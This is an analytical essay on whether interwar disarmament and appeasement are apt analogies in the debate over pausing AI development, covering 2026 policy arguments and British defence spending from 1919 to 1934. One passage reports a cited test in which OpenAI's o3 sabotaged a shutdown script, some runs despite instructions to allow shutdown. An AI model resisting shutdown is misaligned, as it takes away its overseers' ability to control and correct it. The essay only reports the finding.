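# Appeasement and interwar disarmament as analogies in the argument against pausing AI development

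## The argument that restraint rewards the reckless, and the events it cites

The restraint argument holds that if cautious actors hold back from a dangerous technology, reckless ones gain an advantage, and everyone ends up less safe than if the cautious had carried on. It is a standard reply to proposals for a pause in artificial intelligence (AI), which would halt the development of systems more capable than today's best for a set or indefinite period. Critics also raise it against a slowdown, which is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, short of a halt. Many of them cite the 1920s and 1930s, when, on the familiar telling, the democracies disarmed and made concessions while Germany and Japan armed, and the result was the Second World War.

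The argument bundles several claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. Laid out separately, they make five premises:

1. A capable rival will not restrain itself, whatever we do.
2. Our restraint gives that rival an advantage it can use.
3. We cannot win the advantage back in time.
4. The rival's lead would be worse than the danger of going on ourselves.
5. We cannot reach, and then check, any agreement that binds the rival.

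"We" means whoever is considering a pause, usually the United States or one of its AI companies. The rival is nearly always China.

A defence scholar and a physicist, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), give an unusually complete version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They regard China as a revisionist power, a state that wants to overturn the existing distribution of territory or power, and they think it favours international limits on AI for two reasons. First, American law would hold American companies to the limits, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored them. Second, China trails in the most capable models and in the hardware that runs them, so it would benefit from a rule that slowed everyone else while it sped up. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI is America's strategic asset China plans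 to dominate* states premise 2 in one sentence: "Every delay on our end inadvertently helps Xi's AI advance."

A pause can help a rival catch up without giving it an advantage it can use. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of a 2023 debate, gives the example of Western companies on the verge of dangerous AI with China two years behind. The West could pause for slightly less than two years to do safety research and still be ahead. But Alexander points out that nobody may know how long the lead is, or when the dangerous systems are close.

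The argument needs premise 3 because a side that misjudged its lead might otherwise hope to catch up by working harder. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, contrasts AI with the Cold War arms race. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built missiles faster. But Thiessen argues that better AI helps to build better AI, so the side in front also improves faster. The column quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence technology firm Anduril, as saying that such a lead may be "never recoverable".

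Premise 4 requires only that losing the AI race be more dangerous than continuing development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this comparison in June 2026 when he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, says more bluntly that the realistic path is to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small". This concedes that continuing is dangerous, which is consistent with premise 4.

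Even if all four of these premises are true, they count only against stopping alone. Premise 5 extends the argument to stopping together. It depends largely on verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find the same inventory in either case. Someone can reject premise 5 without expecting a treaty soon. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, expected none from the US-Chinese talks planned for September 2026, but wanted the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development.

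There is a gap between premises 1 and 5. "Whatever we do" is a strong phrase, because a rival might ignore an example and still respond to a bargain. Someone can be sure that China would not follow an American pause but unsure whether it would sign and keep a treaty.

### The events of 1919 to 1939

- **28 June 1919.** Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles with the victors of the First World War. It capped the German army at 100,000 men and provided for an Allied commission to monitor compliance, as German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty* (1919) records. It allowed Germany no submarines and no air force. The opening words of the military part, reproduced in Harvard Law School's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), describe these limits as making possible a general limitation of all nations' arms.
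- **6 February 1922.** The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which fixed the relative size of their battleship and aircraft-carrier fleets. The conference had opened the previous November, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).
- **September 1931.** Japanese forces began their seizure of Manchuria, in north-eastern China.
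- **2 February 1932.** A general disarmament conference opened at Geneva, with 59 states taking part.
- **14 October 1933.** Adolf Hitler, German chancellor since January, pulled Germany out of the conference, as EBSCO's *Geneva Disarmament Conference* recounts. Germany left the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, in the same month. The conference petered out in 1934 without a treaty.
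- **December 1934.** Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the naval treaties. The notes to the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)* give the date.
- **March 1935.** Germany announced conscription and an air force, both of which Versailles had forbidden.
- **18 June 1935.** Britain agreed to a German navy of up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage.
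- **7 March 1936.** German troops entered the Rhineland, the western border region that Versailles had closed to them.
- **30 September 1938.** At Munich, Britain, France and Italy agreed with Germany that Czechoslovakia must hand over the Sudetenland, its largely German-speaking borderlands.
- **1 September 1939.** Germany invaded Poland. Britain and France declared war two days later.

### Conceding, disarming and pausing

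Appeasement means making concessions to a rival's demands to avoid war, though people often use the word for this whole sequence. Unilateral disarmament means cutting one's own arms without a matching cut by rivals. A government can do either without the other. At Munich, Britain conceded the Sudetenland while it was rearming. The United States did roughly the reverse in January 1932, when it refused to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria after letting its own navy fall below the strength that the naval treaties permitted.

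Arms control is an agreement between rivals that limits the number, type or use of weapons on each side. Its appeal is that the other side gives something up. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation in Washington, saw that accepting limits on his own fleet would oblige the Americans to shrink theirs. The Versailles limits were not arms control by this definition because they bound only Germany, although Dodge and Hochberg list them among arms control's failures. The naval agreement of June 1935 between Britain and Germany was both appeasement and arms control. Britain conceded a fleet that Versailles forbade and that Germany had already been building for several years, but it also tried to limit that fleet's size.

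Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Britain tried it in March 1939 with a guarantee to Poland, but the guarantee failed. Deterrence can be combined with arms control, though critics of appeasement tend to present it as the alternative to every kind of restraint. The historian David Kaiser, writing in Time, explains the 5:5:3 ratio of American, British and Japanese battleships as an attempt to make naval war among the three too risky to start.

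Pauses differ in a similar way. In a unilateral pause, a company or country stops whatever others do. A conditional pause starts or continues only if named others also stop. In a mutual pause, all the leading developers or states stop together by agreement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed pausing in a post of 6 December 2026, quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause unilaterally, but that both should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought such a pause very unlikely but worth trying for. He therefore treats premise 5 as probably true rather than settled.

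Much of the public argument ignores these distinctions. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause and an opponent keeps arguing against a unilateral one. It quotes David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests for a pause, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* dismisses a treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, turns to the proposals of two left-wing American politicians, and concludes that "unilateral disarmament does not work". That phrase describes a country stopping alone rather than a treaty, though a treaty might fail for other reasons.

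"Appeasement" fits a pause even less well, because a country that pauses out of fear of its own technology is not yielding to anyone's demand. It would be yielding only if the rival had asked for the pause, which is roughly what Dodge and Hochberg believe about China's proposals for global AI rules.

### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form of such an argument. Two cases, a source and a target, share certain known features, and the source has some further feature. So, plausibly, the target has that feature too, or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and even a long list of similarities may give it very little support if none of them is relevant to the further feature.

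The encyclopedia gives an example from British law. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a maker of ginger beer owed a duty of care to a customer made ill by a dead snail in the bottle, partly because the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later extended the principle, by analogy, to engineers whose careless repair brought down a lift, even though a lift has almost nothing in common with a bottle of ginger beer. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. That single difference removed the reason for the duty. A difference that affects whether a lesson carries over is a disanalogy.

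The restraint argument is an analogy between the period from 1919 to 1939 and the present competition in AI. The shared features include rivals with opposed aims, a technology that brings power, and the lack of any authority above states that could make them keep their word. Proponents infer that restraint by the cautious will end badly in AI because it ended badly between the wars. A critic can dispute that account of the history, or accept it and point to a relevant difference between the two cases.

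The interwar events do not bear equally on the five premises.

| Premise | Interwar events cited for it | What would have to hold for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The rival will not restrain itself | Germany left Geneva and rearmed; Japan left the naval treaties | China would press on whatever the United States did |
| 2. Restraint gives it a usable advantage | Germany and Japan gained ground on powers that had held back | The rival could turn the time gained into power |
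| 3. We cannot win it back in time | Britain and France went to war in 1939 before they had finished rearming | A late starter could not close the gap before it mattered |
| 4. The rival's lead is the worse danger | Almost none | Losing the lead would be worse than what our own systems might do |
| 5. No binding agreement is possible | Germany evaded Versailles; Geneva produced no treaty | The rival would refuse to sign, or would cheat and get away with it |

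Under premise 3, the difference that Thiessen and Brose stress supports the argument that restraint rewards the reckless. In the 1930s, factories could build aircraft faster once a government decided to pay for them. If AI speeds up its own improvement, a lost lead would be harder to recover than any in that decade, and the interwar record would understate the danger. But the argument would then depend mainly on a claim about AI, which the history does little to support.

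For premise 5, the German case is narrower evidence than those who cite it often want, because enforcement failed after detection had largely worked. The German army hid weapons from the outset, but by late 1933 France had "plenty of evidence" of German rearmament beyond the treaty's limits, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's December 1933 report, *GERMANY QUITS LEAGUE AND ARMS CONFERENCE*. Dodge and Hochberg agree that the other governments knew, and blame them for lacking the will to enforce the terms. They claim that for AI, detection itself cannot work, which may be right, but Versailles is not an example of detection failing.

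The interwar period offers almost no support for premise 4. A government in the 1930s could worry that new arms would cost too much or alarm its neighbours, but it did not have to worry that a battleship might escape its navy's control. Dodge and Hochberg do raise that possibility for AI. They cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. They nonetheless conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible. Their precedents, Versailles and the Soviet arms treaties, are about adversaries who cheat, so they cannot show whether such adversaries are a greater danger than loss of control over AI.

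## How the analogy appears in debates on pausing AI

Opponents of a pause borrow the vocabulary of the 1930s when they speak of disarming, surrendering and handing the lead to a dictatorship, but in print they seldom mention Munich or Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who made the agreement there. The names may come up more in speeches, podcasts and social media posts. The clearest interwar precedents in published arguments are the treaties of Versailles and Washington, and the writers who cite them are mainly attacking agreements with China.

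### Interwar precedents

Dodge and Hochberg come closest to the popular story. In their paper of 13 July 2026, they recall that the democracies failed to arm sufficiently "even as Hitler took power" and made his aims plain. They take their general lesson from the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* that adversaries cannot agree on arms limits that matter. They see the rival's aims as the main problem and the weapons as secondary.

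The example combines two different failures. Germany's evasion of Versailles supports premise 5, that no agreement can bind the rival, and the democracies' military weakness supports premise 2, that holding back gives the rival a usable advantage. But Versailles did not cause that weakness. It limited only Germany, so Britain and France could have built up their forces without breaking it.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that Cold War arms treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons they covered, while an adversary that ignored the treaties went on learning. If the same were true of AI, a country that paused would fall behind in understanding the technology as well as in using it.

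The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, cites the naval treaty in *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in May 2026. The paper warns that a binding agreement can fail in two ways. A party may leave openly, as Japan did in 1934, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty's limits. Or a party may stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it began a vast secret weapons programme straight after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The institute thinks an AI agreement could fail in either way, since "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage" to count. It wants the United States to talk to China and set up crisis channels, but to sign nothing that limits American companies.

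Japan's departure supports premise 2 better than premise 5. The institute itself says the treaty seemed to work for about a decade, which would be a very long time in AI. Japan also gave two years' notice, so its rivals knew in advance that it was leaving. The Soviet case is a stronger warning about agreements, because the states that complied did not detect the cheating, but it is not from the interwar period. The article does not argue for premise 4, since it does not compare the danger of a broken agreement with the danger of having none.

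Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, a 2023 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, take their precedents from before and after the period of interwar disarmament and appeasement. They were answering an open letter of March 2023 that called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Their main precedent is the battleship-building race between Britain and Germany before 1914, which had no finishing line and allowed either side to recover from falling behind. They argue that AI is a race of this kind, and that even a temporary lag is dangerous because a rival may see a chance that will not last. Their example is Japan, whose leaders decided in late 1941 to attack the United States because they expected their dependence on it to grow. They suggest that Xi might move against Taiwan for a similar reason if China briefly drew level in AI.

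Prasad and Welch use history more carefully than most. Their argument gives a mechanism for premise 2 and does not need premise 3, since they think a lost lead is recoverable. They also say the United States should extend its lead unless safety concerns "become overwhelming", a condition that other opponents of a pause tend to omit. However, the Japanese example can also count against racing. Japan struck because it expected its position to get worse, and a China that expected to lose the AI race might reason the same way.

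In April 2026 Fortune (2026) described a manifesto co-written by Alex Karp, the chief executive of the military software company Palantir. It says America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about advanced AI weapons. It also calls the disarmament of Germany after the Second World War an overcorrection that contributed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This nearly reverses the usual interwar lesson that the victors were wrong to let Germany rearm, since Karp thinks they kept it disarmed for too long. His target is also narrower than a pause, because he is addressing technology workers who refuse to build weapons.

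Thomasberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley Tech for Whom?*, uses the 1930s to argue against Karp's own programme. He draws on the economic historian Karl Polanyi's account of how corporate interests helped fascism to rise in that decade, and warns of a merger between technology monopolies and the state, which he thinks Karp is proposing. A supporter of a pause could also use the analogy, by comparing the researchers who warn about AI to Winston Churchill, whose warnings about German rearmament went largely unheeded.

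### The language of disarmament and surrender

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems, until safeguards were in place. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The moratorium would be closer to a slowdown, since companies could keep training better systems in existing data centres.

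Politicians from both parties quickly criticized the bill. Critics said it would disarm the United States in a race with China that many consider existential, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026) reported that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, used that word on the day of the announcement. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag", and another Democratic senator, John Fetterman, agreed with him, according to PBS. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Burgum calling a moratorium "a complete capitulation" to China.

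The politicians use the language of 1938 but assert premises 1 and 2 without offering a precedent for either. "Disarm" is also a poor description of the bill, which, according to NOTUS, would ban the export of AI chips to other countries until the protections were in place. A state that disarms alone does not usually cut off its rivals' supplies as well. The critics may still be right that China would gain, but they would have to show that it could do so without American chips.

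*The Perils of Pausing AI*, published in the Washington Free Beacon in August 2026, ends with the phrase "unilateral disarmament" and draws on the history of nuclear weapons. According to the article, five recognised states had the bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty began, and four more have acquired it since. It argues that American protection did most to stop others, because allies expected the United States to defend them. Israel, by contrast, built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and the treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan. The article concludes that a similar treaty on AI would fail because Washington has no comparable guarantee to offer.

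*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) reads the record more generously. It calls the whole system of treaties, alliances, inspections and export controls "remarkably successful" because few states got the bomb and no two nuclear powers fought a direct war. The last claim is too strong, since India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999. Still, the two accounts disagree less than their tone suggests. Both treat American protection as part of what limited the spread, and four new nuclear states in more than half a century is a failure only if one expected none. It is harder to say whether an AI treaty could work without that protection, and the Free Beacon has a fair point there.

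The nuclear history bears on premise 5. For premise 1, the article relies on current events, chiefly an attack in which Chinese hackers used a freely downloadable AI model against Taiwanese government websites. It grants that AI carries "immense risks" but argues that the proposed remedies would not reduce them. This again leaves premise 4 without an argument, because the remedies could fail to reduce those risks even if the rival's lead were not the greater danger.

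### The same reasoning without the history

Most uses of the restraint argument don't mention history. The argument reached Congress within weeks of the 2023 letter, when a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned three witnesses about AI that April. According to Fox News, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who opposed the proposed pause, asked whether America's competitors would consider "taking a break".

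Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, answered with premise 5. He thought a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to arrange. Josh Lospinoso, head of the technology firm Shift5, relied on premise 1 and expected adversaries to continue developing AI. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, argued for premise 2. He said that China required its generative models to "display socialist characteristics" and that a pause would help such models become the world's standard.

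In Fox News's account, none of the three cited a historical precedent. They feared that America would lose influence over the norms and values built into AI, a modest harm compared with the interwar danger of losing a war. They also did not oppose every kind of restraint. Matheny wanted the government to license new models and tighten controls on AI exports.

In July 2023 Karp wrote that hesitation over military AI "will be punished", and Fortune (2023) reported this alongside the view of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, that a pause would benefit only China. About a year after the open letter, the author of an essay from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, complained that China had pressed ahead while Americans were calling for a moratorium. The author compares China with the Soviet Union, which wanted to remake the world but lacked the economic and technical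 means that China now has. The essay mentions the Nazis in a passage about genetic profiling, where the author says China could do what Himmler and Mengele only dreamed of. This is an argument for premise 4, about how bad the rival's victory would be, and is unrelated to the appeasement of Hitler.

By 2026 politicians were using the argument against much smaller delays than a pause. Rep. Liccardo, in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), told fellow Democrats that slowing innovation would let China write "the rules for the next century". In June David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, opposed a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. Sacks said America was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to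 China*. By that estimate, America would still be ahead after a two-month delay. If every month counts equally, this is also an argument against any safety test that takes time, however useful.

The debate was most concentrated in September 2026, after Amodei published an essay on the 12th asking AI companies to slow down. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. On the 15th the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would cost America its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026) relayed his remarks in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The experts Qi interviewed saw little difference between Johnson and Amodei because they thought both wanted to contain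 China. Johnson's two claims fit together awkwardly, because Amodei, who heads one of those companies, had just said that the industry needed to slow down.

A day later, Leavy (2026) developed premise 2 more fully than usual in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published on the British website UnHerd. He distinguished two ways to win. A country can reach superintelligence first, or it can supply the open-weight models, free to download and modify, on which everyone else builds. He thought Amodei's plan threatened both, because rules requiring that an owner be able to withdraw a model would shut out open models, which nobody can recall once others have copied them. He argued that China already leads in that market and that the Chinese model Qwen had reached three billion downloads in six months. Here the usable advantage is commercial and diplomatic influence in the developing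 world, which does not depend on anyone reaching superintelligence or on a war.

Companies reason about one another in the same way, but some of their staff have drawn the opposite conclusion. In July 2026 thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking Washington to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. The letter followed an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later connected the intrusion to its own internal testing. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the game theory term for a case in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back.

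The signatories accept premises 1 and 2 about their competitors but reject premise 5. They have some reason to reject it, because a government can hold every company in its territory to the same rule. No authority can do that for the United States and China, so the companies' solution does not automatically apply to states.

### Cold War precedents

Writers on AI who draw historical analogies usually choose nuclear weapons. The subheading of Thiessen's 17 September column, for example, warns that a "nuclear-style freeze" would hand the advantage to Beijing. The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, so the phrase describes a mutual pause. The warning, however, applies to a halt by the United States alone, or to one that China secretly broke.

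Thiessen contrasts AI with the missile race to support premise 3, but the history shows only that countries could recover from setbacks in that race. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) also stresses the difference, and thinks a slowdown among companies and countries could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2 June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson draws on the Cold War to argue for an agreement. Ferguson, who chairs a group at Stanford's Hoover Institution that applies history to present problems, barely mentions the interwar years. He refers to the 1930s as the decade when the American securities industry accepted regulation and German chemists discovered nuclear fission. He compares America's present lead in AI to its monopoly of the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and the danger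 of a clash over Taiwan to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He compares the AI companies to New York's warring mafia families.

He proposes détente, the easing of tension that produced the arms treaties of the 1970s. He wants the companies to commit to no longer releasing ever more advanced models to the public, which would restrict who can use the models without necessarily halting their development. The American and Chinese governments would then agree to keep the most dangerous models from spreading, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to do for nuclear weapons.

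Ferguson thinks China has a reason to accept limits. The Soviet Union would not discuss them until it had caught up, but China should want to talk now, because it is behind and fears what America might do with its lead. Dodge and Hochberg also start from China being behind, but they conclude that its interest in limits is a ruse to slow America down. Both accounts fit the fact that China is behind, so that fact cannot settle the matter. Ferguson disagrees with Dodge and Hochberg over whether China would still keep to the limits once it could overtake America.

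They also disagree about what might lead China to move against Taiwan. Ferguson fears that China, afraid of an American cyberattack on its weaker systems, might act first and take control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the island's chip factories. He says China might not even need to invade if it could assert a right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports. Prasad and Welch have the opposite worry, that an American pause would give Xi a brief opening. Both fears are plausible. Choosing between them depends on what makes a rival attack, and neither the atomic monopoly nor the battleship race can settle that for China today.

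### Who promoted the race story

Critics of the restraint argument also point to the people who benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces the story through a decade of lobbying. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, at a Senate hearing prompted by a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead.

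The story became a standard lobbying tool. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, also made one of the few outright statements of premise 4, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI's submission to the administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. Palantir and Scale AI, which had pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, won large defence contracts.

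Whether China would exploit an American pause does not depend on whether Palantir makes money from saying so, and Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. Motive matters more when listeners have to take a claim on trust, as the officials did with Altman's account of a secret Chinese project. Transformer has its own interests, which it discloses. Its main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic. Anthropic has used the race story to argue for stricter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has used it to argue for looser ones.

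The charge also fits 2026 less well than earlier years. By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace, and the restraint argument was coming mostly from politicians and columnists, some of whom suspected the companies of a different self-interest.

Transformer's better objection concerns the facts behind premise 1. China's main plan for AI does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Its government had not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led race to human-level AI would require. Alvin Wang Graylin, a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, called the claim that China would not slow down if America did "complete BS". The evidence about Chinese plans weakens the claim that China is racing America to superintelligence.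 It does not show that China would stop if America did, because a country can decline to race for superintelligence and still take a lead that someone else gives up.

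## Disarmament by Britain and Germany, 1919 to 1934

Britain and Germany come closest to testing premise 2, that holding back gives a rival an advantage it can use, because both had far smaller forces in 1932 than in 1918. Britain made most of its cuts without waiting for other countries to match them, while the victors of the First World War imposed Germany's. If the premise holds, Britain's restraint should have given Germany an advantage it could use.

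### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. This became known as the Ten Year Rule. According to Peden (2009), in *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939*, the rule was meant to help the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, get the cuts he needed to balance the budget.

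At first the ten years ran from 1919, so the navy and air force could argue that they should be ready for a major war by 1929. In July 1928 the government made the rule self-renewing, so that at any given date the services had to assume the next major war was ten years away. Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, pressed for the change. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that it was dangerous to be "nine and a half years away from preparedness" because of such an assumption.

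The Ten Year Rule was a rolling assumption with no end date, so someone had to notice the danger and cancel it. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald wanted to cancel it in 1931, but his foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, successfully opposed him. The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria and attacked Shanghai, but warned the armed services that this did not permit them to spend more during the Depression.

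The spending figures in the table come from *UK Defence News, 1920-1938* (Crafts, 2012), which draws mainly on The Economist's reports on each budget. The exception is the amount spent in 1929–30, which comes from an official answer in Hansard (1934), the record of Parliament.

| Financial year | Planned (£ million) | Spent (£ million) | Planned, at 1938 prices (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | 193.4 | 189.5 | 138.7 |
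| 1922–23 | 138.1 | 111.0 | 118.4 |
| 1923–24 | 122.0 | 105.8 | 112.1 |
| 1924–25 | 115.3 | 114.7 | 103.9 |
| 1925–26 | 120.5 | 119.4 | 107.8 |
| 1926–27 | 116.6 | 116.7 | 105.7 |
| 1927–28 | 115.1 | 117.4 | 108.4 |
| 1928–29 | 114.6 | 113.5 | 108.1 |
| 1929–30 | 112.6 | 113.7 | 107.1 |
| 1930–31 | 110.1 | 110.5 | 109.8 |
| 1931–32 | 109.6 | 107.3 | 117.6 |
| 1932–33 | 104.4 | 103.0 | 115.0 |
| 1933–34 | 108.9 | 107.9 | 121.0 |
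| 1934–35 | 113.7 | 113.9 | 124.5 |

Britain's defence spending fell most steeply early in the period, from about £766 million in 1919–20, when the country was still paying for the end of the war. In 1922 a committee of businessmen under Sir Eric Geddes proposed large further cuts, including 50,000 men from the army and 35,000 from the navy. The government accepted about two-thirds of the proposed defence savings, but then spent so much less than planned that it achieved the full amount.

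After that, cash spending fell slowly but prices fell faster, so in real terms the defence budget was slightly larger in 1932 than in 1925. It did not shrink after the rule became self-renewing. Some accounts of continuous disarmament rely on cash figures like those Neville Chamberlain, as Chancellor, gave Parliament in 1934. He said at the time that he had not adjusted them for changes in the value of money.

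In 1919 the Treasury set a target for military spending of £135 million in a normal year, equivalent to £93.5 million at 1938 prices. The target was never met, and spending came close to it only in 1922–23. The following year the government approved an air force of 52 squadrons for home defence and 30 new cruisers. Crafts reports that the historian John Ferris considers this the largest rearmament programme of the period before 1936, although the next government allowed only part of it to go ahead. In 1929 The Economist complained that the cost of armaments had fallen disappointingly little in five years.

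Historians now give the Ten-Year Rule less weight than they once did. Ferris found that neither the rule nor Treasury control had much influence on strategy until 1925. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, argues that even its later effect was smaller than historians had assumed, though the Treasury did use it to strengthen its position against the armed services.

### Why Britain held back

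The need to save money was the most constant reason for Britain's disarmament. Interest on war debt took around two-fifths of the government's budget in the 1920s, and spending on pensions and unemployment had also grown. According to figures in Hansard, defence fell from 39 per cent of the budget in 1913–14 to about 14 per cent in 1925–26, although the amount spent rose by more than half. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* quotes an argument from 1919 that armaments were the only place to make large savings because the government could not cut education.

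The Treasury based its policy on this shortage but did not refuse every request. As Chancellor, Churchill weighed the cost of different ways to guard against Japan's growing navy (International Churchill Society, 2012). Japan was the only naval enemy that British planners took seriously in these years.

The public also favoured low spending, and the parties broadly agreed on it. It is harder to show that the peace movement weakened the forces. According to Edgerton (2008), in *The British military-industrial complex in history*, the movement's biggest campaign was against private arms manufacturers and the arms trade, and it won a Royal Commission on the subject in 1935. Packard (2009), in *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, finds that neither public anger nor the government's rules on arms exports seriously damaged the manufacturers.

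Above all, Britain faced no obvious enemy in Europe. A Liberal Party plan of 1928, which Edgerton quotes, treated defence spending as an insurance premium. Britain had spent about 2 per cent of national income on defence in the late nineteenth century, 3.5 per cent in 1913 and 3 per cent in 1928. The Liberals saw no greater danger in 1928 than in the 1880s, so they thought the premium too high. Cabinet minutes from that year, kept by the National Archives, also record a suggestion that tight finances and growing international security would reduce arms more effectively than conferences had.

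Britain cut its forces when Germany, its most likely European enemy, was nearly disarmed, whereas people who argue against an AI pause today can name the rival and describe what it is building. The British case therefore mainly shows how long a country can take to notice a new rival. It is less useful for judging whether a country should hold back when a rival is already racing.

### The dispute over British weakness

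The traditional view is that the cuts left Britain's forces and arms industry unable to respond when danger came. In *Introductory*, the first chapter of the official history of British war production, Postan (1952) reports that Britain spent an average of only about £23 million a year on buying and maintaining weapons in the ten years to March 1933. That was roughly a fifth of the defence budget, so total spending could hold steady while the forces received very little new equipment.

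The army suffered most, with about £2 million a year for weapons and stores. It had 375 tanks in 1936 and classed 304 of them as obsolete. In 1937 it was still using wooden dummies in place of heavier tanks on manoeuvres. The air force had 42 home squadrons at the start of 1934, ten short of the target set in 1923. Aircraft firms had so few orders that one, Westland, made steel beer barrels to stay in business.

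Postan thought the loss of industrial capacity was worse still. The Royal Arsenal at Woolwich employed 65,000 people in 1918 and fewer than 7,000 by 1933. Britain had at least four great armament firms before the First World War, but only one, Vickers-Armstrong, in 1934. Shipbuilding lost about half its insured workforce between the early 1920s and 1935. Postan judged that the remaining capacity for arms production "could not be expanded at short notice".

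The navy was in better shape than the other two services, even though it was the only one under treaty limits. On paper it could match the Japanese fleet, which was the standard the government had set. Many of its ships were old, but the treaty limits were less to blame for this than Britain's own budget. Postan attributes the problem largely to a lack of money, since Britain was replacing destroyers and submarines more slowly than the treaty allowed and could not afford to modernise its battleships as fast as Japan and the United States did.

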